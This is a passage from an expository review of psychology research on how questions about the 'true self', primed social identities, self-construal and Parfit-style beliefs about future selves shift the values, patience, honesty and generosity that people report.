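People's answers about themselves differed only slightly, by a quarter of a standard deviation in Study 1 and 0.15 in the preregistered Study 3. In Study 2, the authentic answers did not differ significantly from the gut answers overall, so people may simply hear "be authentic" as "go with your gut". To check, Kim and colleagues asked 77 more people to answer only as their authentic selves and then describe how they had done so. These participants reported using reason and intuition about equally.

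People may give their authentic selves high moral standards out of vanity. Study 4 was meant to address this by asking about a typical person, whom participants have less reason to flatter. The gap was larger than in the other studies, and Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that vanity was not the cause. The result does suggest that people sincerely believe authenticity makes anyone behave better, but it can't rule out vanity in the first three studies, where participants described themselves.

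The within-subjects design is a bigger problem, because a participant who has to price the same act twice, once "authentic" and once "rational", can easily guess that the researchers expect two different prices. Kim and colleagues also ran two between-subjects studies, in which each person answered under only one instruction, and found no significant difference in either. They argue that the within-subjects design may exaggerate the size of the effect but not its direction, and that the difference may emerge only when people have an alternative to authenticity in mind. When they pooled all eight of their studies, including four reported only online, they found a significant overall effect.

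This defence works for a claim about what people believe, since participants who see the two instructions side by side do associate authenticity with higher moral standards. But a person in an interview normally hears only one version of a question. The between-subjects studies are closer to that situation, and in them the word "authentic" had no detectable effect. Two null results don't prove that the effect is zero, but they do mean that Kim and colleagues have not shown that asking people to be authentic changes the values they report, let alone the values they hold. The results also can't show a change in motivation, because nobody in these studies was offered money.

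If Kim and colleagues are right that the contrast matters, the woman with the savings might answer differently if an adviser says "Forget what's sensible, what do you really want?" than if the adviser asks only what she really wants. An experimenter could test this by asking some people the question with the contrast and others the question without it.

### The gut and the head

Before he got engaged, Charles Darwin listed the reasons for and against marrying. One of the reasons against was "terrible loss of time". Many modern readers find the list comic, though few would laugh at someone who chose a pension that way. Oktar and Lombrozo (2022), in *Deciding to be authentic*, suggest that people think some choices should express the true self, and believe intuition does this better than analysis.

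Oktar and Lombrozo ran five preregistered experiments. In the first, 654 participants recommended intuition for some kinds of decision and deliberation for others, and these recommendations predicted how they said they would choose. In the second, 555 participants judged people who had chosen by intuition or deliberation. Intuitive choosers could seem more authentic or more committed, but only the judgements of authenticity varied across kinds of decision in the same way as the recommendations. A third experiment, with 631 people, replicated the findings and ruled out some other explanations. The last two experiments (177 and 526 people) varied how important it was to be authentic, which affected how strongly participants recommended intuition and endorsed taking advice from a human expert or an algorithm. So a person's view of what a choice is for can change how they think they should make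 it, and perhaps how much they reflect.

In *Feeling Certain* (2019), Sam Maglio and Taly Reich tested whether choosing by gut feeling makes a choice seem truer to oneself, in four experiments with more than 450 people in total. According to Medical News Today, participants chose between equally attractive apartments, DVD players, mugs or restaurants, either by gut feeling or by weighing the pros and cons, and then said how well the choice reflected their true self. Those who used their gut thought the choice reflected their true self better, and they were more certain of their choice. Maglio's explanation, reported in the University of Toronto's *Go with your gut, and you'll be more certain about your choice*, is that feelings come to us automatically and we can't escape them, which is also how we think of our true selves.

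Researchers in China got the opposite result. In *Understanding the Authentic Self Through Intuitive and Deliberative Modes of Choice* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 151 participants chose between phones, hamburgers, films and clothes in an experiment closely modelled on one of Maglio and Reich's. Those who deliberated thought their choices reflected their true selves more (6.16 out of 7) than those who used intuition did (5.80). Two further experiments, with 256 and 124 people, had the same result for choices such as whom to date and where to travel.

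Hu and colleagues think the reason is cultural. People who see the true self as tied to their relationships would need some thought to work out what it wants. That may be right, but they did not compare countries directly, and most of their participants were women of about twenty. In the second and third experiments, they also prompted "intuition" by rushing people. The intuitive group in the dating study had ten seconds to choose, while the others had to wait 34 seconds before answering. A rushed person may feel that a choice is less their own simply because they had no time to read the options properly.

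In the first experiment, the instructions affected how authentic the choice felt, but the three groups (intuitive, deliberate and uninstructed) did not differ significantly in which products they chose. This is relevant to reported values because people may feel more strongly that a choice reflects who they really are without wanting anything different.

Feeling authentic is weak evidence that someone has found out what they value. In *Understanding the Relationship Between Perceived Authenticity and Well-Being*, Rivera, Christy and colleagues (2019) point out that many views hold that knowing oneself is very hard, or that there may be no true self to know. If so, people can feel authentic without having discovered anything about themselves.

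In the first study of *The Head, Heart, and Soul*, about 1,200 people considered decisions in which intuition favoured an action and deliberation opposed it, or the reverse. Some of the actions were innocent, like buying a sandwich, and others were bad, like stealing one. Participants were slightly more inclined to think that a person truly preferred the action when intuition favoured it (*d* = 0.18). Whether the action was bad had a much larger effect (*d* = 0.91), and this effect was larger when participants imagined themselves in the situation (*d* = 1.15) than when they imagined someone else (*d* = 0.67).

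Participants also said where the true preference showed itself. When the gut favoured the bad action, an estimated 51% said the head and 15% said the gut. When the head favoured it, 46% said the gut and 15% said the head. So most of those who chose either the head or the gut chose the one that favoured the good action.

People describe their own method differently. In a supplementary study, the researchers asked 200 people in general terms what reveals a true preference in a moral decision. More than half (56%) said gut instinct, 30% said careful thought, and only 11.5% said whatever is good or right. People seem to have a theory about the gut and the head, but when they judge a particular case they go by what they think is morally right instead, apparently without noticing. An interviewer who asks people how they know what they truly want may therefore get a sincere but wrong explanation.

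### The self in the brain or the heart

Some people also think of the self as located in a particular part of the body. Across eight studies in *Who You Are Is Where You Are*, Adam, Obodaru and Galinsky (2015) found that people generally locate the self in the brain rather than the heart. This tendency was weaker among women, Indians, and people the researchers had prompted to define themselves by their relations with others. Where participants located the self also affected their judgements on controversial medical issues.

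In the last study, the researchers led some participants to locate the self in the brain and others to locate it in the heart. Participants then wrote a letter supporting a charity for either Alzheimer's disease or coronary artery disease, and could donate to it. They made more effort and gave more when the disease affected the organ where they had just located the self.

Because the participants gave up money and effort, this is better evidence of a change in motivation than anything in the studies of gut choice. It is harder to say whether the self-model caused the change. Several minutes of thinking about the brain may make a brain disease more vivid and worrying, wherever people locate the self. To test this, an experimenter could have a third group think about the brain for just as long without locating themselves in it. The donation could also reflect a passing interest. A follow-up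 some weeks later would show whether people still cared more about the disease after they had stopped thinking about where the self is located.

### Does the question return only what people already think good?

Suppose the man with two desires goes to a counsellor, who asks what his true self wants. If he thinks sex with men is wrong, he will probably answer that his true self wants to resist it. If he later decides it isn't wrong, he will probably say that his true self is gay and that he got his old belief from his upbringing. Both times he has repeated his moral view, but it now seems to have the authority of his true self. He might even count one reason twice by treating his answer as a further reason to hold the view ("I believe it's wrong, and deep down I know it's wrong").

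A contributor to the International Cognition & Culture Institute's *'True self' Journal Club* raises a related worry about the concept itself. The contributor describes the findings as a widespread need to believe that the true and the good are the same, and quotes the psychologist Nina Strohminger's own phrase for the true self, "a hopeful phantasm".

The counsellor can reasonably reply that he asked about the man's values, so the answer should reflect what the man thinks is good. Nobody complains that a film critic's choice of the year's best film only reveals which films the critic admires. Reflective values depend on endorsement, so it would be much stranger if the man's answer had nothing to do with what he approves of. On this view, the circularity is harmless as long as nobody treats the answer as independent evidence that the man's moral view is correct.

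This reply works best when the man has already made up his mind. If he came to the counsellor because he can't decide whether his desire is wrong, the question doesn't help him much. It may also hide his uncertainty, because "my true self wants to resist" sounds like something he has discovered, when it could be a guess.

The reply also relies on the assumption that what people think is morally good is the same as what they care about. The woman with the savings cares about her pension, which is neither wrong nor noble. Lee and Feldman's participants attributed fewer neutral changes to the true self than good or even bad ones. If people think about themselves in the same way, a question about her true self could lead her to understate what she wants for herself and overstate what she wants for her parents and charity. Given Kim and colleagues' null results, though, the wording alone might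 not change her numbers.

What people see as good in the true self may also be what other people consider good. Lee and Feldman found that participants were slightly more likely to see a change as true to the self when they thought it fitted social norms, with correlations mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. In Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017), people said that losing a widely shared moral belief would change who they are more than losing a controversial one. A woman whose most distinctive conviction is unpopular might therefore leave it out when she describes her true self, though she would defend it if asked directly.

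However, people don't simply equate authenticity with good behaviour. In Kim and colleagues' first three studies, participants set higher prices as their authentic selves for harm, unfairness, disloyalty and impurity overall, but not for defying authority. Kim and colleagues suggest this may be because people think of authenticity as partly opposed to obedience. If so, "What does your true self want?" is not quite the same question as "What do you think is right?" Researchers could measure how much the answers differ by asking each half of a group one of the questions, or by asking the same people both questions some weeks apart.

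The counsellor's reply fails completely when one person answers for another. Suppose a daughter has to choose a treatment for her unconscious father and asks herself what he would want, deep down. The experiments on liberals and conservatives suggest that she will be inclined to see her own values in him, and she may sincerely believe she is respecting his. She would do better to start with what he said and did when he could still decide for himself, including the things she disapproved of.

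## Social roles and the independent or interdependent self

The daughter choosing a treatment for her father might also be a nurse. If a doctor asks her at the bedside what should happen next, she will probably think as a daughter. If the doctor asks her as a fellow professional in the corridor, she may think as a nurse and give a different answer. Her answer can change with the role she has in mind, even if she has no view about her true self.

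A *social identity* is the part of a person's picture of themselves that comes from a group they belong to or a role they fill, such as mother, Catholic or accountant. *Identity salience* is how prominent such an identity is when the person answers a question. According to self-categorisation theory, which the psychologist John Turner set out in the 1980s, cues in the surroundings can make one identity temporarily more salient, and the person then behaves more as they think someone with that identity should. Psychologists call such a cue a *prime*. In most of the experiments below, the prime is a short questionnaire that looks like routine background questions.

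Oyserman (2009), in *Identity-based motivation*, argues that choices often depend on identity even when the link isn't obvious, partly because people feel that their identities are stable. Oyserman, Elmore and Smith (2012), in *Self, Self-Concept, and Identity*, give the examples of ordering a burger and offering a bribe. People think they can decide such things without weighing the pros and cons, because they already know what kind of person they are.

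### Choosing as one self and judging the choice as another

LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk (2010), in *The conflicting choices of alternating selves*, varied which identity was salient and then asked participants to make choices. They tended to choose options that fitted the salient identity, whether it was a role (student, family member) or a culture (Chinese, American).

Shafir (2003), in *Context, conflict, weights, and identities*, describes two experiments from an early manuscript on the same subject. In one, half of a group of undergraduates answered a short survey on topics like mixed bathrooms in dormitories, which was meant to make them think about their social lives. The other half answered a survey on political issues, which was meant to make them think of themselves as scholars. All then made hypothetical choices between a serious item and a frivolous one, such as *The Economist* and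 *Cosmopolitan*. Those who answered the political survey chose the serious items significantly more often.

The other experiment involved people born in China, Taiwan and other East Asian countries who had lived in the United States for an average of 15.7 years. Half received everything in Chinese and answered questions such as which Chinese landmark they would like to visit. The other half received everything in English and answered similar questions about America. All participants then said whether they would prefer an unusually coloured car, order an unfamiliar dish, return a favour, and cooperate in a game that rewards betrayal. LeBoeuf and Shafir scored the answers from 0 (typically Chinese) to 1 (typically American), and the scores were higher when participants had been reminded of their American identity (p < 0.003).

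The effects could have other explanations. A political survey might put anyone in a serious mood, and a question about returning a favour may mean something slightly different in Chinese. The best evidence against these explanations is that the effects appeared only in people who held the identity in question and identified with it, whereas a serious mood should affect the other students too. But the experimenters could not randomly assign how strongly students identified, so those who identified strongly may have differed from the rest in other ways.

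LeBoeuf and colleagues also found that people were less satisfied with their choice if a different identity was salient when they came to evaluate or consume it. For example, a woman who gives her parents 50 when she thinks of herself as a daughter may be content with that at a family lunch but regret it when she is alone with her pension statement. This fits the idea that each identity reveals a different real value. It doesn't prove it, because satisfaction is also self-reported, and the salient identity could distort that report just as it could distort the original choice.

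One small study tested a situation similar to the savings example. Shafir and his colleagues asked sixty women at a food bank in Trenton, New Jersey, either about their families or about what they did for fun. The women then said how interested they were in things such as opening a savings account with a minimum monthly deposit or taking an evening course on managing money. The women asked about their families gave somewhat more "responsible" answers, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p < 0.07), and Shafir calls the results highly preliminary.

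Effects may also be larger for magazines and cars than for pensions. Kim and Han (2024), in *The effects of identity salience on product judgment*, found that how much a salient identity affects people's judgement of a product depends partly on the product's practical usefulness.

### Patience and risk with real money

Benjamin, Choi and Strickland (2007), in *Social Identity and Preferences*, tested whether identity affects patience and willingness to take risks. Their first experiment involved 71 Harvard undergraduates of Asian descent and 66 white undergraduates. Half answered questions about the languages their families spoke and how many generations of them had lived in the United States, and the other half answered questions about meal plans and cable television. All of the students then made 46 choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one a week later, and 18 choices between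 a guaranteed $4 and a chance of $8. The researchers picked one of these choices at random and paid it by cheque, post-dated if the student had chosen to wait.

In a second experiment, 511 students at Temple University and the University of Michigan answered questions about race (such as sharing a room with someone of another race), gender (such as living on a mixed dormitory floor) or living off campus. The table shows the interest rate the median student required to wait one week for a payment. Its figures for the second experiment are from Temple.

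| Students | Salient identity | Effect on patience | Effect on risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American | Ethnicity | Required interest fell from 8.8% to 2.1% | None found |
| White, first experiment | Ethnicity | None found | None found |
| Black, with long-standing US roots | Race | Required interest fell from 23.2% to 10.9% | None found overall |
| Black, from immigrant families | Race | Fell by 0.7 points, not significant | None found |
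| White, second experiment | Race | Fell by 0.4 points, not significant | None found |
| Men and women | Gender | None found | None found |

Benjamin and colleagues explain these results with a simple model. Suppose *x₀* is what someone would choose if none of their identities mattered, and *x_C* is what they think a member of their group should choose. Their actual choice is a weighted average of the two:

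x = (1 − w)x₀ + w·x_C

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the strength of the person's tie to the group. A prime temporarily strengthens that tie. Suppose the woman with the savings would give her parents 20 if she ignored all her identities, and thinks a good daughter would give 60. If being a daughter normally has a weight of 0.25, she gives 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30. If her mother phones and the weight rises to 0.75, she gives 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 50.

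The model resembles the identity-value model and has a similar weakness. Benjamin and colleagues assume that primes move people towards their group's norms, and they infer the norm from the direction of the change. Some scholars had argued that Black Americans with long-standing US roots have a norm of impatience. When students from this group became more patient after the prime, the researchers concluded that the norm favours patience. That may be right, but nobody asked the students beforehand what they took the norm to be, so the same reasoning would have produced a norm to fit any result.

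The results do not seem to come from students guessing what the experiment was about. At Michigan, 90% said they had not thought about what the experimenters wanted, and none of the others made a guess that involved race or gender. The primes also had no effect on anxiety or on scores in a short mathematics quiz, which suggests that they did not upset the students or make it harder to calculate interest.

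The second experiment is weaker than the first. There were no significant effects on how often people chose to wait, and the effect on Black students appeared only when the analysis accounted for the amounts on offer. That effect was significant at Michigan (p = 0.006) but not at Temple (p = 0.353). Between 35% and 53% of students in each group had some doubt that the researchers would pay as promised. Among those who had no such doubt, the effect of race on the patience of Black students with long-standing US roots was about the same size but no longer significant. These students became more cautious about risk, and white students became more patient. With so many groups and outcomes, some of these differences may be due to chance.

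A cue that led people to accept less interest changed their behaviour, at least with sums of up to $15. The effect on patience lasted at least 12 minutes, but the researchers did not follow up to see whether it lasted longer. Even a brief effect can have lasting consequences. Benjamin and colleagues give the example of a worker who thinks about her race while filling in a pension form and chooses a higher savings rate. Most people rarely change that rate afterwards, so she might save more for decades after the thought has passed. Her continued saving would be poor evidence of a lasting change in her values.

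### Bankers tossing coins

The best-known experiment on occupational identity was about honesty. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. Some answered seven questions about their jobs, such as which bank they worked for, and the others answered seven about topics such as how much television they watched. Everybody then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but the researchers paid only those whose total was at least as high as that of a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial.

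Nobody could tell whether a particular banker had lied, but an honest group should win about half of its tosses. Bankers who had answered questions about television reported winning 51.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for those asked about their jobs. Cohn and colleagues estimate that about 26% of the second group cheated. Similar questions had no significant effect on 133 people in other industries or on 222 students, who were asked about banks. According to Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, Maréchal and colleagues had also found that prisoners cheated more in a coin-tossing game when reminded of their criminal past.

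The bankers reminded of their jobs also agreed more strongly that "social status is primarily determined by financial success". Cohn and colleagues treat this as a sign of materialism, but it is weak evidence that the bankers had come to value money more. The statement is about how society works, and a person can agree with it and wish it were false.

Another possibility is that they had come to expect more cheating from their colleagues. Shafir describes an experiment in which people cooperated less in a game when the researchers called it the "Wall Street" game than when they called it the "community" game. The name could remind players of a competitive identity, but it could also change what they expect from the other player. Cohn and colleagues tested this by asking 142 other bank employees to predict what their peers would report. Reminding them of their jobs did not change their predictions.

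Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, argues that the data can be interpreted another way. The results might also be due to chance, with p-values of 0.033 for the main comparison between the two groups of bankers and 0.048 for the comparison between bankers and students.

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. They found some dishonesty among the bankers but no significant increase among those who had been thinking about their jobs. In the larger sample, excluding the roughly 30% who said they were familiar with this kind of research, bankers who had answered questions about their jobs reported 5.3 wins out of ten on average, compared with 5.2 for those who had not. Agreement with the statement about status did not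 rise significantly either.

Part of the explanation may be that the reminder did not work in the Middle East. Both studies tested it by asking people to complete word fragments, some of which could make banking words. In the original study, the bankers who had been asked about their jobs found more of these words. In the Middle East they did not, and 47 of the 71 completed "_ _ o c k" as "clock", while only two wrote "stock". Rahwan and colleagues point out that the fragments may have been a poor test, because these bankers worked for a commercial bank and would have had less reason to think of stocks. This can't explain the result in Asia-Pacific, where the researchers used words like "credit" and "branch" and the reminder clearly worked.

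Rahwan and colleagues also offered less money (up to about $140, compared with $200) and told participants the study was about professional norms, whereas Cohn and colleagues said it was about life satisfaction. These differences probably mattered little. Rahwan and colleagues compared the two descriptions and found no significant difference in dishonesty.

The two teams agree that the choice of banks could explain a good deal. Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two commercial banks took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. Many of the institutions were worried about what the study might find, so those with the most to hide probably stayed out. Cohn and colleagues replied that the bank they studied had been in several major legal disputes over its business practices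 and did trading and investment banking (Ritter, 2019, *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest*). Rahwan and colleagues add that public expectations of bankers vary from place to place, so banking culture may vary too.

If workplace norms determine how staff behave when they think about their jobs, reminding them of their work should have no bad effect at an honest bank, so the 2019 results are compatible with the theory. But this defence makes the original finding very hard to test, because a bank with a bad culture is unlikely to let researchers in. Recruiting bankers individually rather than through their employers would partly solve this problem. Until someone does this with a large sample, the 2014 result is evidence about one bank, and the effect there may have been smaller than it looked.

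We can't predict how making an identity salient will affect people's behavior without knowing what that identity means to them. *Authority matters* cites a study in which making religion salient led Protestants to contribute more to a shared fund and Catholics to contribute less.

### The independent and the interdependent self

People also differ in how they relate to their roles in general. In *Culture and the Self* (1991), the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama distinguished two kinds of *self-construal*. People with an independent self-construal see themselves mainly as separate from others and define themselves by their own traits, abilities and wishes. People with an interdependent self-construal define themselves mainly by their relationships and their place in a group. Markus and Kitayama argued that the independent kind is more common in the United States and western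 Europe, and the interdependent kind in Japan and many other places.

A person's self-construal is different from the role she has in mind. A woman with an independent self-construal can think of herself as a daughter and conclude that she is one who makes her own decisions. A woman with an interdependent self-construal may count her parents' wishes as part of what she wants, even if nobody has mentioned her parents.

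The cultural differences show up in choices as well as in self-descriptions. Shafir cites research in which Westerners tended to pick the unusual item from a set, East Asians tended to pick one that blended in, and members of collectivist cultures cooperated more in games. But countries also differ in wealth, schooling and law, and researchers can't randomly assign people to grow up in one culture or another. The contrast between East and West is also too simple. *Beyond the 'East–West' Dichotomy* (Vignoles and colleagues, 2016) reports surveys of people from 55 cultural groups. It identifies seven separate ways of being independent or interdependent, and Western groups did not score as independent on all of them.

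Gardner, Gabriel and Lee tried to isolate the effect of self-construal in *"I" Value Freedom, but "We" Value Relationships* (1999). In their best-known task, participants read a short passage about a trip to a city and circle the pronouns, such as "I" and "mine" in one version and "we" and "ours" in the other. In the first experiment, white American students primed with interdependence moved towards more collectivist values and judgements, and their self-descriptions changed along with their values. A second experiment compared students in the United States and Hong Kong. The primes had more effect when they went against the dominant outlook of the student's culture, so independence primes affected Hong Kong students more and interdependence primes affected Americans more.

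Circling pronouns gives people no new information about friendship or freedom, so the students probably didn't learn anything relevant to their values. The task is also subtle, which makes it harder to guess what the experimenters want. But afterwards the students only rated values and made judgements. The experiments therefore show that reported values changed, but not that the students would give up anything for the values they now rated more highly.

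Oyserman and Lee combined the results of many such experiments in *Does Culture Influence What and How We Think?*, a 2008 meta-analysis. The primes had moderate effects on how people related to others and on styles of thinking, but only small effects on values and on how people described themselves. The effects were similar in direction and size to the differences between countries, which supports the idea that self-construal contributes to those differences. But most of the experiments were run when researchers seldom preregistered their studies and often left null results unpublished, so even the small effect on values may be an overestimate.

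Other brief primes have done badly in large replications. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) reports attempts to replicate thirteen earlier findings with 36 groups of participants, more than 6,000 people in all. Showing Americans their flag did not make them noticeably more conservative, and showing people money did not make them noticeably more supportive of the existing social system. The project did replicate the framing effect in the disease problem, so it could detect real effects. Neither of the failed primes was about self-construal, but both were brief cues meant to change what people endorse, so their failure is a reason to be cautious about the pronoun task too.

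A weak prime is little evidence about the influence of a lifetime in a culture, because circling "we" nineteen times doesn't change a student's parents or memories. The effect of a prime also can't be predicted from a difference between groups. In the Harvard experiment, Asian American students were somewhat less patient than white students when nobody had mentioned ethnicity, but thinking about their ethnicity made them more patient. An interviewer who wants to know whether someone's self-construal affects their answers would learn more by asking how they see themselves in relation to their family than by looking up their nationality.

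### Speaking from a role and responding to a cue

Shafir thinks a person's choices should reflect the wishes of the whole self rather than depend on accidents such as which identity happens to be salient. Some cases support him. Benjamin and colleagues cite a study in which people who voted in a school were more likely to support raising taxes for education. A voter who learned that the building had influenced her would probably not consider it a good reason for her vote.

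But people sometimes adopt an identity deliberately. Suppose a judge has to sentence a burglar a month after her own house was burgled. As a victim, she would like to see him locked up for years, but she sets that aside and answers as a judge. Her role affects her answer far more than a questionnaire about her job could, and people want it to. She knows which role she is speaking from and can explain why it should settle the question, even if it makes her more lenient. A father choosing a school for his son can say much the same about thinking as a parent. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard uses the term "practical identity" for a role under which a person values themselves.

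People sometimes knowingly follow the norms of an identity. *Authority matters* describes surveys by Pickup and colleagues in Britain and the United States, in which people understood the norms of their political identities and chose to follow them, though this meant giving something up. How much they gave up depended on how salient and strong the norm was, so even a deliberate choice can vary with the setting.

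An answer can be a person's own even if they didn't notice what affected it. The students at Michigan apparently did not notice that questions about race had affected their patience, but some of them might have stood by their choices if the researchers had told them. Conversely, a banker may know that he becomes greedier at work and wish that he didn't. The better test is again whether the person, once told about the role's effect, still thinks the role should influence this decision. An experimenter could find out by explaining the prime after people make their choices and letting them change those choices before payment, but none of these experiments did so.

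The same distinction applies to attempts to use identity for good ends. Benjamin and colleagues raise the possibility that a well-meaning government could use identity primes to get people to save more, and note that companies and politicians have their own reasons for using them. Cohn and colleagues suggest changing the norms that go with working at a bank, and mention proposals for an oath like the one doctors take. An oath also makes an occupational identity salient, but openly, and bankers can read it before they agree to it. PBS, in its coverage of the study, distinguishes between bankers and people who happen to work at banks, and an employee who takes the oath only to keep his job may still belong to the second group.

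Shafir also points out that settings and identities tend to go together. Generals decide in places that remind them they are soldiers, and investors decide surrounded by talk of money. He expects this to make their choices more extreme than their "true average" across all their identities. This isn't a concern for the judge, because nobody wants her sentence to be an average of what a judge and a burglary victim would choose. But when a general is deciding whether to bomb a town, it might be better if his identity as a father also had some influence. So an average is useful only if each identity in it is relevant to the decision.

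No institution has decided which role the woman with the savings should answer in. She has reason to answer as an individual with a pension to think about, because the money is hers, but also as a daughter, because her parents raised her and may soon need help. Her adviser shouldn't treat her answer of 50 as an error just because she was thinking as a daughter when she gave it. But if she was thinking that way only because her mother had phoned, he shouldn't treat it as final either. He could tell her how the call probably affected her answer and ask which of her roles should count in this decision, and for which parts of it. She might say that she wants to decide as a daughter how much her parents need, and as a future pensioner how much she can afford to give them.

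## The self over time and the belief that no lasting self exists

The woman with the savings keeps less for her old age and gives more to charity when she thinks of herself as someone who will change greatly. *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit, makes the best-known argument that this could be reasonable.

### Parfit's argument

Parfit thought that most people take their own survival to be a deep, all-or-nothing fact. Suppose someone wakes up tomorrow with a man's memories and character. Most people feel there is a further question of whether this person is really him, and that the answer must be yes or no. Parfit denied that any such further fact exists. His argument runs roughly as follows:

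1. A person is not a separate thing, such as a soul, over and above a brain, a body and a series of experiences.
2. What matters in survival is therefore not identity itself but psychological links, such as memories, intentions and traits of character that carry over from one time to another.
3. These links can be stronger or weaker, and the direct ones are nearly always weaker over longer periods.
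4. It can be rational to care less when one of the grounds for caring holds to a lesser degree.
5. So a person can rationally care less about their more distant future.

Parfit supports the claim that there is no separate self by imagining surgeons who replace some of a man's cells and change some of his psychology to match someone else's. The man survives if they change very little but not if they change everything. In the middle cases, Parfit thinks, anyone who knew exactly which cells and memories had changed would know the full truth about what had happened. Asking whether the man "really" survived would be like asking whether a political party that split in two still exists.

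Parfit uses another imagined operation to argue that identity isn't what matters in survival. Surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and two people wake up, each with his memories and character. He can't be both of them, and nothing could make him one rather than the other. If identity were what mattered, he should dread the operation as much as death. But he argues that it isn't as bad as death, because his relation to each of the two people contains everything that ordinary survival does.

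Parfit distinguishes psychological *connectedness* from *continuity*. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as a woman's memory of her wedding or a conviction she has held since she was twenty. Continuity needs only an overlapping chain of such links. A man who could always remember yesterday but nothing earlier would have an unbroken chain of memory, yet most people would hate to lose their past in this way. Parfit concludes that connectedness matters too, and connectedness fades with time.

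Suppose a man will have a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years. He has many more direct links to himself tomorrow than to himself in forty years, so Parfit thinks he can rationally care less about the distant pain. An opponent might object that every part of the man's future is equally his. Parfit replies that all of a person's relatives are equally relatives, and that these include the birds outside the window if we go back far enough. Yet nobody thinks the birds should inherit as much as the person's children.

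The argument allows people to care less about their distant future but doesn't require it, and so far it doesn't address concern for other people. Parfit reports that when he gave up his belief in a further fact, he became less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about the lives of others. He calls this "simply a report of psychological effects" and adds that others may react differently, a possibility psychologists have since tested.

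### Making next year's self seem like someone else

Psychologists usually define connectedness as the share of defining psychological features that a person expects their future self to keep. They measure it by asking people to rate how similar they will be in a year, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same), or to choose among pairs of circles that overlap by different amounts.

Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, used two methods to change how stable people believed their identity to be. In one, 141 university students read a short passage a week or two before graduation. It said either that graduation would radically change their core identity or that identity is fixed by the end of adolescence. The students then chose between a $120 gift card in a week and a larger one in a year, knowing that one of them would receive a card they had chosen.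 Those who read that their identity would change wanted an average of $67 extra to wait, compared with $51 for the others.

The other method gives people no new information about whether they will change. Bartels and Urminsky asked 97 undergraduates how easily they could think of either two or ten reasons why their identity would stay stable over the next year. Ten sounds hard, so they expected the students asked about ten to take the difficulty as a sign that they weren't very stable. Those students did rate themselves as slightly less connected to their future selves than the students asked about two (4.29, compared with 4.71). In hypothetical choices, they also bought a laptop 1.8 months earlier on average, although the price was falling, and valued $100 in a year at about $48 today, compared with $65 for the other group.

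People who expect to change may not know what they will want next year. To test this, Bartels and Urminsky let some participants choose a shop for their gift card when it became usable and made others choose at once. Being able to choose later made people more willing to wait, but the passage about change had much the same effect in both groups. In another study, 57 students rated their connectedness three weeks before choosing between gift cards, and those who felt more connected were more patient (a correlation of 0.29). An earlier study by Shane Frederick had found no such correlation.

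A passage about change might also suggest decline. Molouki and Bartels (2017), in *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, asked 292 people to imagine that their characteristics would improve, worsen or just "change", and to rate from 0 to 100 how far they would stop being themselves. The average was 27 for improvement, 50 for deterioration and 44 for unspecified change, so people who are told they will change may react almost as though they had been told they would get worse. Bartels and Urminsky's checks suggest that their own passages did not imply decline, since the passages had no detectable effect on whether people expected their future self to be a better or worse person. But Molouki and Bartels's result does mean that a woman who expects to become wiser may feel close to her future self even if she expects to change a lot.

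Parfit also said he would welcome losing his laziness and his fear of flying, even though he would then have fewer links to his future self.

### Giving away the future self's money

If people care less about their future selves, they might give away more of their future money. *Selfless giving* (Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols, 2013) tested this in three studies with real donations. Participants had a one-in-four chance of winning a small bonus ($6 in the first study) and decided in advance how much they would give to Save the Children. Some would receive the bonus in a week and others in a year. Few people expect to change much in a week, so connectedness to the future self should matter only for money due in a year.

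| Study | Participants | How connectedness varied | Money due in a week | Money due in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 online workers | Participants rated it | No correlation with giving (0.04) | Less connected people gave more (−0.26) |
| 2 | 155 online workers | Two or ten reasons, then a passage | No difference | Less connected group gave more (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 140 students | Passage only | No significant difference (p = 0.31) | Less connected group gave more (p < 0.05) |

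Study 1 is weak evidence by itself. The two correlations did not differ significantly (p = 0.07), and participants rated their connectedness after they had decided, so generous people may have convinced themselves that they would change. Studies 2 and 3 randomly assigned people to conditions, and in both the effect depended significantly on the date. This makes it less likely that participants were trying to please the experimenters, because each participant saw only one date and would have had to guess that a passage about change was supposed to matter for a year but not for a week.

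Study 3 also tested other explanations. The passage didn't significantly change how well students thought they could invest the money or how much they cared about their reputation. It did lead them to expect their tastes to change, but students who expected this were no more generous. The students also made hypothetical choices between money tomorrow and more money in a year. Those who had read that people change chose to wait 18.0 times out of 32 on average, compared with 21.6 for those who had read that people stay the same. Among students whose bonus was due in a year, the less patient ones gave more (a correlation of −0.30 between patience and giving).

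In Study 4, Bartels and colleagues asked whether it also matters how connected people feel to the recipient. Participants listed the ten people closest to them, leaving out partners and children. They made 21 hypothetical decisions about how to divide $155 between one of these people now and themselves at some point in the next fifty years. In a session two or three weeks earlier or later, they rated how connected they felt to each friend and each future self. Many felt closer to their best friend than to themselves in thirty years.

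Across the 21 decisions, the average amount given away correlated strongly with the average gap in connectedness (0.71), but averaging across people hides most of the differences between them. The typical correlation within one person's answers was only 0.10 for those who did the ratings first and 0.34 for those who did the decisions first. The final analysis included only 68 of the 199 people who began the study. Part of the result also has a simpler explanation, since people like their best friends more than their acquaintances and have other reasons not to want money in fifty years, such as the chance that they will die before then.

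### More generous and less patient

Bartels and Urminsky suggest that models of choice should include a number that scales future benefits by connectedness. A simple version of this idea explains why the same belief makes people kinder to strangers and worse at saving.

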